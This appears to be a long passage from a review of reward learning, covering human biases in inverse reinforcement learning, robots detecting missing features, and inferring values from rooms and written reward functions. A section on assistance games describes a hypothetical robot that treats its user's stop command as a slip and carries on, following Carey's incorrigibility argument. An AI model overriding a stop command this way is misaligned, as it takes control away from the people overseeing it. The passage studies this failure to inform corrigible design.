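| Same planning in every task, nothing more | 2.6% | 72.4% |

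Learning which mistakes people make worked better on average than assuming that they make none or make them at random. However, the neural network planned poorly. When the person was optimal, an exact planning program inferred rewards good enough to collect 98% of the available reward, compared with about 87% for the network. The exact program scored 96% for a naive, impatient person, although it wrongly treated that person as optimal. It scored only 9% for a person whose choices were simply noisy.

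Shah and colleagues concluded that learners needed a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known biases. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) take such an approach with real people. Their method assumes that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and uses the data to learn how this number changes with the situation.

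The study used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. Its method predicted 64.7% of moves correctly on the road and 71.8% on the motorway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Measures of foresight also correlated with people's reported anxiety in the first task and impulsivity in the second, which suggests that the method captured real differences between people. But the rewards it inferred were consistent with those from the standard method, so its better predictions are evidence of a better account of how people plan, not of what they want.

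### Good predictions, wrong values

The last row of Shah and colleagues' table shows a more extreme case, in which the network with the fewest assumptions predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing about what people wanted. It scored 2.6% for every kind of person, so the rewards it inferred apparently depended very little on how anyone behaved.

Steinhardt and Evans warned of this problem in 2017. Training pushes a learner to predict actions, but nobody observes the values behind them. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that wrongly infers that she enjoys boring work will still predict her actions correctly on 99% of days. One that infers her actual goal could be right every day, but a few small errors about how the work leads to that goal would make its predictions less accurate than the first learner's.

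More detailed records might favour the right explanation, because people who study for an exam do it differently from people who study for fun. Steinhardt and Evans consider this argument reasonable but cite language modelling as a reason for caution. Researchers had expected models based on grammatical structure to beat simpler ones that predicted each word from the few before it, but the simpler models predicted better.

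They also showed how inference from procrastination fails when the model of the person is wrong. A simulated person had nine days to do a tedious task and did it on the last one. After six days, a model that assumed noisy rationality gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the task. When she did it, the model attributed her choices mostly to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its initial value. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

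Impatience is only one thing a model can leave out. Steinhardt and Evans discuss three others:

- **What the person could do.** If a learner wrongly thinks someone could have taken an action, it may infer that she wanted to avoid it. It may also struggle to decide what counts as an action. When a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it is debatable whether this reveals anything about his values, but software that labels it as an ordinary action has already settled the question.
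- **What the person knew.** Someone who walks to a café that has closed may seem to have wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting her password may seem to enjoy resetting it.
- **What the person was planning.** Most records are snapshots of many people, which makes long plans hard to see. A website that follows one student for months may record her reading course notes but not the exam she passed or the job it led to.

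In their review of travel research, Tran and colleagues similarly argue that when a model leaves out people's beliefs and constraints, the effects of these can distort the reward it infers. For example, if a driver avoids a bridge because she thinks it is closed, the model may infer that she dislikes bridges.

A learner that is wrong about which options a person had can infer the opposite of what she wants. Suppose a shopper wants to spend as little as possible but buys a £3 packet because she can't see the £1 and £2 packets. A learner that thinks she considered all three will infer that she likes paying more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the worst case, the person's choice is the worst, under her true reward, of the options the learner thinks she had, so the learner moves strongly towards the opposite reward. Other mistakes about the options do less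 harm, so a designer who is unsure what the options were may be able to choose assumptions that do less damage if they are wrong.

### How much do small errors matter?

No model of people will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it can give badly wrong ones. When people can vary their actions continuously, as when steering a car, there is always some possible person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts, however close the match is required to be, but whose reward the learner infers badly wrong.

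Their proof uses a strange person, who differs from the model only in the exact actions the learner happened to record. She might be unusually fond of turning the wheel by 14.32 degrees but not by 14.31. Real people are unlikely to be like this, so Hong and colleagues looked for a condition that rules it out. Roughly, as an option becomes more rewarding, a person who has come to prefer it must not switch back. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make her choose vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition,

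$$E\left[\lVert \hat\theta - \theta \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where *θ* is the list of numbers that define the true reward, *θ̂* is the learner's estimate, and *D* is the average KL divergence between what people do and what the model predicts. The constant *c* is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the model's error therefore halves the most that the expected squared error in the reward can be.

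The condition fails in some simple navigation problems, and the guarantee can be too weak to use. Hong and colleagues also give a formula that limits how large *D* can get when a person is more short-sighted than the learner thinks. With four possible moves and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 720 if the person discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.99. *D* could never be that large in such a case, so the limit doesn't rule out any possible value.

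Their experiments were more encouraging. In simulations of people who were short-sighted, too confident of their control or still learning, small errors in the model of the person never caused large errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The learner's estimate of where they were trying to land improved as the researchers moved its model of them from near-perfect play towards an imitation of how they actually played.

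This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and each change moved the model directly towards the right answer. A designer who adds a new bias to a model doesn't know whether the change is in the right direction. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify the true reward if the model were correct, which sets aside the problem that behaviour alone can't identify it.

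### When a richer model does worse

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, found a case in which a more realistic model didn't help. People who know that a robot is learning from them may exaggerate, as parents do when showing a child how to tie a shoe. If walking on the grass is allowed, they may walk on it deliberately to show that it is. A robot that expects teaching will therefore take a person's staying on the path as strong evidence that grass is forbidden, while one that expects ordinary behaviour will draw a weaker conclusion.

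Milli and Dragan proved that, in theory, a learner that wrongly assumes a person is teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person isn't. They tested this with data from 60 people who moved across a grid of tiles in three colours, where each colour was either safe or lost them points. Some people earned points only from their own moves. Others also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them, so they had a reason to teach.

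The robot designed to expect teaching did worse with people who weren't teaching, as the theory predicts. But it also did slightly worse with people who were trying to teach, even though its model predicted their moves better. The second difference was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the richer model did not help where it should have helped most.

Differences between people explain part of the result. The ordinary model described 30% of the would-be teachers better than the teaching model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot using the teaching model fell to 90%, too small a drop to explain the full result. Giving the robot a more accurate model that mixed both kinds of behaviour didn't help.

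They also proved that a model can predict behaviour better than another but infer preferences less accurately. Suppose three people prefer tea and six prefer coffee. Two of the tea lovers buy tea and one buys juice, while four of the coffee lovers buy coffee and two buy juice. Two models both assign tea lovers a two-thirds chance of buying tea and a one-third chance of buying juice, but they assign different probabilities to what coffee lovers buy.

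| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a coffee lover buys coffee | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that a coffee lover buys juice | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability of all nine purchases | 0.0033 | 0.0008 |
| Probability given to the true tastes of all nine people | 0.125 | 0.148 |

Model A matches the purchases exactly and makes them four times as probable. Yet a learner does better with model B at working out who prefers what, if it starts by thinking that each person is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. Only the three juice buyers are in doubt. Model A gives each of them a 50% chance of preferring coffee, and model B gives each a 67% chance, which happens to be the right proportion. (The paper prints the last figure in the table as 8/81, or 0.099, apparently a slip for 4/27.)

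Model B does better because its error offsets the error in the 50% starting assumption. Coffee lovers outnumber tea lovers two to one, and with a starting assumption that reflected this, model A would do better. The example mainly shows that correcting one error at a time can make the results worse if that error was offsetting another. It gives little reason to prefer bad models.

### Telling beliefs from preferences

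A man who walks to a closed café may have wanted coffee or a walk. Even if the learner knows he wanted coffee, it can't tell how much he wanted it without knowing how likely he thought it was that the café was open. Suppose the walk is worth the effort to him whenever the value of the coffee, multiplied by the probability he gives to the café being open, is more than 1. A 90% chance of a coffee worth 1.2 is enough, and so is a 10% chance of one worth 11.

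*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews research in economics and computer science on separating rewards, beliefs and impatience. Behaviour provides too few numbers to determine all three. If someone faces ten situations with two possible actions in each, a complete record of her habits contains ten independent numbers, each the probability that she takes the first action in that situation. Her rewards could take 20 numbers to describe, and her beliefs about what each action leads to could take 180.

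Researchers make up the difference with assumptions, and the table shows what some of them make it possible to identify.

| What researchers assume or observe | What they can then identify |
|---|---|
| The reward is known, and beliefs follow a simple pattern | Beliefs |
| People's beliefs match what really happens | Beliefs, from records of what follows each action |
| Beliefs and impatience are known, as is the reward of one action in every situation | All the other rewards |
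| The same person acts in two worlds that work differently enough | Rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them |
| Experts with different planning horizons | Rewards and impatience |

Professional tennis is an example of the first row. Researchers can safely assume that players want to win, so they can use the direction of each serve to infer how likely players think different serves are to succeed. This would be much harder with someone's career choices, because what she wants is also uncertain.

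The scale of the rewards has to be fixed, and assuming a reward for one action in every situation does this. But Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the other rewards will be wrong too, although the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. They give a simple way to get a perfect fit: set the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For a student who studies on 90% of evenings and goes out on the rest, studying gets ln 0.9, or −0.11, and going out gets ln 0.1, or −2.30. A noisily rational person with these rewards would study on exactly 90% of evenings.

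These rewards stop fitting her behaviour when circumstances change. They imply that she enjoys studying for itself, so they predict that she will keep studying after the university cancels the exam. This matters to economists, who often use inferred preferences to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust note that some such predictions are the same whichever of the possible rewards is correct, so a learner can sometimes answer a practical question without knowing exactly what people want.

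The methods in the review assume that people do as well as they can given their beliefs, with some random variation. Tom doesn't do as well as he can, so a learner would also need assumptions about temptation to identify his tastes. A learner could ask the man outside the closed café whether he had expected it to be open.

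## Robots that notice a missing feature

The learners in the walking and block-stacking examples had a list of things a person might want, and only had to work out which of them she did want. A real designer's list can leave something out. A reward function can refer only to features, which are aspects of the world that the machine can measure. If a robot has no feature for how close a cup of coffee comes to a person's body, it will not learn to keep the cup away from her, however often she pushes the robot to correct it.

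Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied this problem with a robot arm with seven joints that carries cups in a kitchen. People teach the arm by guiding it through a whole motion or by pushing it while it moves. The arm scores each motion with a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height above the table and its distance from a laptop, and it learns the weights from this teaching.

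### Learning the wrong lesson from a push

A standard learner compares the motion it had planned with the one the push suggests, and changes its weights to favour the second:

$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} - \alpha\,(\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}})$$

Φ lists each feature's total over the motion, each weight is the penalty for one unit of a feature, and *α* sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose the only feature is height, the planned total is 10, and *α* is 0.1. A push that reduces the total to 8 raises the penalty for height by 0.2, so the robot will carry cups lower.

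This works if the person wanted the cup lower. But she may have been turning a tilted cup upright and lowered the arm by accident. The robot has no feature for tilt, so it still concludes that she wanted the cup lower. Her next attempt to straighten the cup may lift the arm slightly and lead the robot to conclude the opposite. Bobu and colleagues recorded an example in which the arm moved up and down erratically while the cup stayed tilted.

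Tracking uncertainty about the weights doesn't prevent this. A robot that assigns a probability to every possible set of weights still assumes that one of them is right, when none is.

### Estimating how well anything fits

Bobu and colleagues use the noisily rational model, with a motion's cost in place of an option's value. The probability of a motion *x* is then proportional to

$$e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x)}$$

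where *θ* is the list of weights. Designers usually fix *β*, but this robot estimates it together with *θ*. If a motion is nearly the best one under some set of weights, a high *β* explains it well. If it is a poor choice under every set, the best explanation is a *β* near zero, which amounts to saying that the person moved at random. Since people seldom do that, the robot takes a low *β* as a sign that its list of features is incomplete. It also has to keep the overall size of the weights fixed, since behaviour can't separate that from *β*.

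Suppose the robot can move the cup along three routes and considers two rewards, one for staying low and one for avoiding the laptop. Under each reward, the best route has a penalty of 0 and the other two have a penalty of 1. The table shows the probability of each route when *β* is 3 and when it is 0.

| Route the person chooses | Wants it low, *β* = 3 | Wants to avoid the laptop, *β* = 3 | Either reward, *β* = 0 |
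|---|---|---|---|
| Low over the table | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Wide of the laptop | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Wide of her own body | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

If the robot initially assigns equal probability to all four combinations of reward and *β*, three demonstrations of the low route raise the probability that she wants the cup low and that *β* is 3 to 91%. A single demonstration of the third route raises the probability that *β* is 0 to 88%, and three raise it to 99.7%. This is good evidence that she wants something not on the robot's list, though it doesn't show what. The real robot considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of *β*, and the rule was to raise a flag if the most likely *β* fell below a threshold for every set of weights.

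This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so for pushes the robot uses a shortcut based on effort:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2)}$$

The person's push is *u*, and *u*\* is the weakest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. The number of joints is *k*, and *λ* is how much people mind effort. With *k* = 7, *λ* = 1 and a push of strength 5, *β̂* is about 3.5 if the person pushed almost straight down, since a push of 4.9 might have lowered the cup as far. If she was twisting the cup and lowered it only slightly, a push of 1 would have lowered it as far, and *β̂* is about 0.15 because most of her effort went into something the robot can't measure.

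The robot then multiplies the standard update by the probability that its features explain the push. If the probability is 10%, the weights change by a tenth as much as they would under the standard update. The robot learns how *β̂* relates to this probability from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.

### Trying it with people

Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from a laptop, which was on the robot's list of features. Ten of the 12 demonstrations made the robot highly confident in the right reward. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which were not on the list, the robot had low confidence in every reward.

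In a separate study, 12 people who had never used the arm corrected its motion in four tasks. The new method did as well as the standard one in the two tasks where the relevant feature was on the list, and its motions were significantly closer to the intended ones in the two where the feature was missing. Participants also reported less need to undo what the robot had wrongly learned. They did not find the new method significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which is unsurprising because giving a push less weight keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but leaves the cup tilted.

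### Teaching one feature at a time

To straighten the cup, the robot needs to learn the missing feature. It could ask for more demonstrations of the whole task and look for a reward in the raw positions of its joints and nearby objects, but each demonstration reflects everything the person cares about at once. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot instead asks for a feature trace when *β* is low. The person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away.

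Each position in a trace should have more of the feature than every later one, so one trace supplies many comparisons. The traces averaged 39 positions, and a trace of that length gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons in much the way a reward model learns from ratings. The robot then adds the feature to its list and uses the push it couldn't explain earlier to work out how much the feature matters.

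When experts taught a real robot arm, this method produced more accurate rewards than learning everything from demonstrations, regardless of how much data each method had. Twelve other people taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Rewards built on their features were still more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot.

These teachers mostly had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who pushes the arm because its motion makes her uneasy may not know what is bothering her. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort as a feature that people might not know how to show with traces. A later paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), extends the method so that people teach every feature separately before teaching the reward that combines them, but someone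 still has to decide what the features are.

### Naming the feature in words

A language model can suggest what the missing feature might be. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the robot's planned motion and a person's demonstration, and asked which feature best explained the difference. The model named one and wrote code to measure it. The robot then learned new weights, and the process repeated until its motion was close enough to the person's. When the researchers moved the goal in three simulated mazes, the learned rewards achieved at least 99% of the possible score. They achieved 90% in a coffee-carrying task that required avoiding a laptop. However, in the simulations the researchers used the true features to decide when the motions were close enough, and a robot in someone's kitchen wouldn't have those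 features.

Adding features can also clutter the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets a language model broaden or remove features as well as add them. When someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add the laptop, broaden it to all electronics, and remove an irrelevant bowl. In a simulated task that needed all three kinds of edit, this approach scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.69 for Peng and colleagues' method. Twelve people who typed their own corrections also rated the new approach better at interpreting what they meant.

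The method relies on the language model's common sense, so it breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. It also uses words only to decide which features matter, not how much they matter, so it can't use a request to stay even further from the laptop to adjust the weight on that distance. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines what people say with how they push the robot, and uses each to interpret the other. In simulations, this reduced errors in the learned reward by over 70% compared with learning from pushes alone or from simpler combinations of the two.

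### Asking about what people neglected to show

A feature can be on the robot's list and still be missing from the lesson. Someone who is concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass the laptop at any distance, even though she cares about the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this by giving each feature *i* its own *β*:

$$P(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big)$$

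where *φᵢ* is the feature's total over the motion, *θᵢ* is how much she values it, and *βᵢ* is how much attention she paid to it. Only the product *βᵢθᵢ* affects what she does. If it is close to zero, her demonstrations can't show whether she is indifferent to the laptop or was distracted.

The robot therefore asks her:

1. It measures how much each feature varies across her demonstrations. Tilt might stay within two degrees while distance from the laptop ranges from 5 to 60 centimetres.
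2. It compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations that did or didn't take the feature into account, and finds the set of features she most probably neglected.
3. It says, for example, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on this.
4. When it learns the weights, it relies on the new demonstrations for the features it named and on the old ones for the rest.

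In simulations, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm in three ways. After hearing which feature the robot was unsure about, they gave demonstrations that improved its reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best motions. Their demonstrations made it worse by 0.018 when they had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they had first watched the robot's own attempt.

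The improvement depended on the fourth step, the special weighting. Without it, the guided demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied it to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The question therefore seems to have helped mainly because the robot then knew what the answer was about. The question was also ambiguous; some people responded by keeping as far from the laptop as possible and others by showing a safe working distance.

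Demonstrating again is hard for someone who has already struggled to show everything at once, so a follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the robot show two motions and ask which is better. Before asking, the robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of motions for which the person's answer should most reduce its uncertainty, usually a pair that differs in the neglected feature.

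In simulations, the robot's motions scored 13.0% higher than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in a task where the demonstrations had neglected two features. Twelve people tried it in a simulator, sometimes with an explanation of what to focus on. Correcting the robot's starting beliefs and giving the explanation both improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. People found the questions easier with an explanation, but one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. This is a weakness, because answers based only on the laptop can't show how much extra tilt would be acceptable to avoid it. In some simulations, rewards learned this way improved at first and then got worse.

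In both user studies, the researchers told the robot which feature people had neglected, so the studies tested the robot's questions but not its ability to detect the neglected feature. Both methods also start from a list of candidate features. They can detect that the demonstrations neglected a laptop only if the designer remembered to include it. The language model that filters the list keeps what a typical person would care about, so it might remove an unusual concern before the robot could ask about it.

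### What uncertainty about the goal protects against

Missing features matter for assistance games, a well-known proposal for keeping powerful AI under human control. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that in an assistance game, a person and a machine both receive the person's reward, but the machine doesn't initially know what that reward is. It has to treat her behaviour as evidence of the reward, and this can give it a reason to let her switch it off.

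Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting the user decide is worth 6 on average, because she will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to let her keep control of the off switch.

Now suppose the plan swings hot coffee close to her face, and none of the rewards the robot considers includes distance from people. The plan is worth 10 under all of them. If the robot assumes that she makes the wrong decision 1% of the time, letting her decide is worth 9.9, so it prefers to go ahead. If she presses stop, it treats this as a slip. Its uncertainty about the laptop and the table does not protect her, because none of it concerns how close the coffee comes to her face.

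Carey (2017) makes this argument more generally in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The theorems that show machines deferring to people assume that the machine considers the right set of possible rewards and starts with the right probabilities for them. People most need an off switch when the design is flawed, and the flaw may be in these assumptions. To guarantee deference this way, the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far beyond what anyone can program or compute.

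The best reply is that a machine can also be uncertain about its list. The arm does this when it allows for a *β* near zero, and a stop command that none of its rewards can explain would then be a warning that the list may be missing something. But the machine still needs a rule for what to do next. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone should stop and ask for clarification, while one carrying out a task near them could ignore corrections it can't explain and carry on. Ignoring an accidental nudge is sensible, but ignoring a stop command would be dangerous, so a designer has to decide beforehand that the robot will obey a stop command even when it can't explain it.

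Carey similarly recommends making shutdown depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly, though he finds problems with simple ways of doing this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities is enough to make an assistant accept correction in a one-round version of the off-switch problem. This approach seems more promising than trying to complete the list, because a designer can specify "stop when told" without knowing every reason a person might say it.

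Designers can also make the list open-ended. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) replaces the fixed set of goals with goals written in ordinary language, which the assistant can add during a conversation. This would cover coffee near someone's face if anyone mentioned it, but would help less with tacit values. Spizzirri objects more fundamentally that an assistance game can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. If some of her values can't be weighed against each other, the function the machine is meant to learn doesn't exist.

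### Features that leave no sign

A robot can detect a missing feature only if the feature makes people's behaviour look odd. In one of the arm experiments, Bobu and colleagues changed the starting position, so that some people who moved the cup away from their bodies also moved it away from the laptop. The robot became confident that these people wanted to keep the cup away from the laptop. Others took a direct route past the laptop, and their demonstrations gave the robot low confidence in every reward. If it had learned only from the first group, the robot would not have detected that a feature was missing.

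A robot can also infer that a feature is missing when it isn't. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, while the robot's feature gave the best score for lowering it to table height immediately. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy even though the feature was on the list, but all 12 together pointed to the right reward. A low *β* can also mean that the model of how people choose is wrong, and the method can't distinguish this from a missing feature.

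Giving the robot more features makes it less likely that one is missing, but a missing feature becomes harder to notice because some combination of the existing ones will probably fit any single push. The robot might treat each push as a slightly clumsy attempt at something on its list. Bobu and colleagues expect that the robot would need a large and varied set of examples to detect that no single reward explains them all.

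Even a robot that can notice a missing feature will miss one if the person has never had a reason to act on what she cares about. If a robot arm has only carried cups, its owner has never had to push a knife away from her cat, so the robot has had no unusual push to notice.

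## Values read from artifacts: rooms, reward functions and text

People arrange and make things to suit themselves, so those things can be evidence of what they care about, even if nobody watched them do it. For example, the owner of a robot arm may never have pushed a knife away from her cat, but she may keep her knives in a drawer the cat can't open. Researchers have tried to learn values from the state of a room, from the reward functions that engineers write, and from the huge body of text that language models learn to predict.

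### An unbroken vase

People seldom think to ask for what they already have. Someone who sends a household robot to the far door will probably forget to add that it shouldn't smash the vase on the way. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows how the robot could infer this from the state of the room. Alice, who lives there, has been walking around the room for some time, and many of the quickest routes would have knocked the vase over. The vase is still standing, so she has probably been taking care to avoid it.

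The robot didn't see what Alice did. It therefore considers every past that could have produced the room it sees. Assuming that Alice is noisily rational, it adds up how likely each one would be if she had a particular reward function:

$$P(\text{room} \mid \text{reward}) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in this room}} P(\text{past} \mid \text{reward})$$

Suppose eight out of ten quick routes across the room hit the vase. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, it survives one crossing 20% of the time. If she does, it survives, say, 98% of the time. A robot that starts out undecided and finds the vase intact will be 83% confident that she cares after one crossing and over 99.9% confident after five. But a vase in a corner, away from all her routes, would survive whether or not she cared, so the robot would stay undecided no matter how long the vase had stood there.

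Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds against three simpler robots. One followed its instructions literally, one also avoided changing anything, and one avoided changes that would make some states of the world permanently unreachable.

| Task | Instructions only | Avoids any change | Avoids irreversible change | Infers values from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a door without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
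| Go to a door without breaking a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, with no instructions at all | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a train supplied with batteries, as instructed | Succeeds | Partly succeeds | Partly succeeds | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied without being told | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

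The robot that avoided any change immediately stepped on the toy train, because a broken train stays in place. The robot that inferred Alice's values saw two apples in a basket and went to pick more. When it saw that one battery was missing and the train was running, it concluded that using up batteries was fine.

In the last row, the robot knew where Alice had started and could tell that no sensible route went near the vase. When it didn't know where she had started, it avoided the vase, because from some starting points she would have had to walk around it. Not knowing helped only because the robot counted detours she may never have made as evidence that she wanted the vase intact.

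The robot also needs a rough estimate of how long Alice has lived there. If the estimate is too high, an intact vase looks like even stronger evidence that she is careful, but two apples look like weak evidence that she wants apples, since she could have picked many more. An overestimate therefore makes the robot better at leaving things alone than at helping.

These worlds were very simple, and the researchers told the robot how each world worked and which features might matter. They also tuned how much weight the robot gave to its instructions versus the values it had inferred. Someone setting up a real household robot would have no true reward to tune that weight against.

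### Running events backwards

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in very small environments. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to simulated robots by training neural networks to run events backwards from the observed state. The method compares these reconstructed pasts with what someone would do under its current estimate of the reward. If that estimate rewards Alice for breaking vases, the forward simulations contain broken vases but the reconstructed pasts don't, so the method lowers that reward.

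From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the method learned to balance fairly well, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. From ten snapshots of the cheetah running forwards, the method earned 52% of the reward earned by a cheetah trained on the true goal. A much cruder method, designed only to keep the world looking like the average snapshot, earned 47%. The cruder method did far better at running backwards (96%, compared with 59%), so copying how the world looks can be enough for some goals. However, the cruder method didn't learn anything resembling the balancing.

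The snapshots included the speed of every joint, which made the tasks easier. A photograph of a living room contains nothing equivalent.

### Cookie crumbs and messy rooms

People make similar inferences. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 Americans plans of 23 rooms, each with a small pile of cookie crumbs that a visitor had left on the floor. Participants guessed which of three corners the visitor had been heading for and, if there were several doors, which one the visitor had used.

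The researchers compared people's guesses with the output of a model that reconstructs efficient paths from each door to each corner. The model assumes that the visitor was equally likely to drop the crumbs anywhere along the path. If the crumbs lie on both a four-square path to one corner and an eight-square path to another, the chance of finding them in that spot is 1/4 for the first path and 1/8 for the second, so the first corner is twice as likely. The model's answers correlated with people's at 0.94, and its answers tended to be uncertain for the same rooms that people were unsure about.

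Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), in *Traces of Our Past*, review evidence that even young children can look at a picture of a dresser with some drawers open and infer whether someone was searching or playing, and how well the person knew where to look.

The visitors in the crumb study were fictional, so the study shows how people interpret rooms, but not whether their interpretations are right. People often jump to conclusions about a room's owner. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner mention that someone who sees a messy room may decide its owner is disorganised, apparently without working out how it got that way. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess is poor evidence of how clean he would like the room to be, and a robot would need to know about his working hours to interpret it correctly.

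Both methods also assume that a single person shaped the room, but several people may share it, and each has to put up with what the others do. Rooms can also mislead because people display things to influence what visitors think of them. A shelf of philosophy books may be better evidence of how its owner wants to appear than of what they enjoy reading.

Some values leave no trace because nobody had to do anything to satisfy them. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the air, but no one put it there, so a robot that looks for signs of human effort wouldn't infer that oxygen matters. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

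### Ground the engineer never considered

A reward function is also an artifact. An engineer writes it with certain situations in mind, and a robot that knows those situations can work out which parts of it to trust. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that robots treat the reward function as evidence of what the engineer wants rather than a definition of it.

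In one example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She designs its reward function for a place with only grass and dirt paths. The robot later comes across lava, which the reward function doesn't penalise. A robot that optimises its reward function as written may drive straight into it.

Inverse reward design assumes that engineers are noisily rational about writing reward functions. They are more likely to write one the better it makes the robot behave in the place they have in mind:

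$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\beta V}$$

where *V* is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in that place.

Suppose the engineer is choosing whether to include a penalty for grass, which would make the robot go around a lawn. If she cares about the lawn, going around is worth 3 more to her than going across, and with *β* = 1 she includes the penalty 95% of the time. If she would rather the robot took the shortcut, going around is worth 3 less, and she includes it 5% of the time. A robot that starts with even odds on these two possibilities and finds the penalty can therefore be 95% confident that she cares about the lawn.

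Lava is different because there was none in the place the designer had in mind. A penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour there, so the lack of one is no evidence that lava is safe. The robot should remain as unsure about lava as it was before it read the reward function.

To make the calculation manageable, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues convert the written reward into imaginary demonstrations. The robot computes how it would have behaved in the original environment, treats that behaviour as if the engineer had demonstrated it *β* times, and then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A higher *β* represents more confidence in her as a designer.

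### What caution costs

Uncertainty about lava doesn't by itself keep the robot out of it. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and the detour takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to three possibilities: stepping on lava subtracts 10, makes no difference, or adds 10.

| Route | Lava costs 10 | Lava makes no difference | Lava is worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
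|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes the direct route, as it would if it followed the reward function literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which is the detour.

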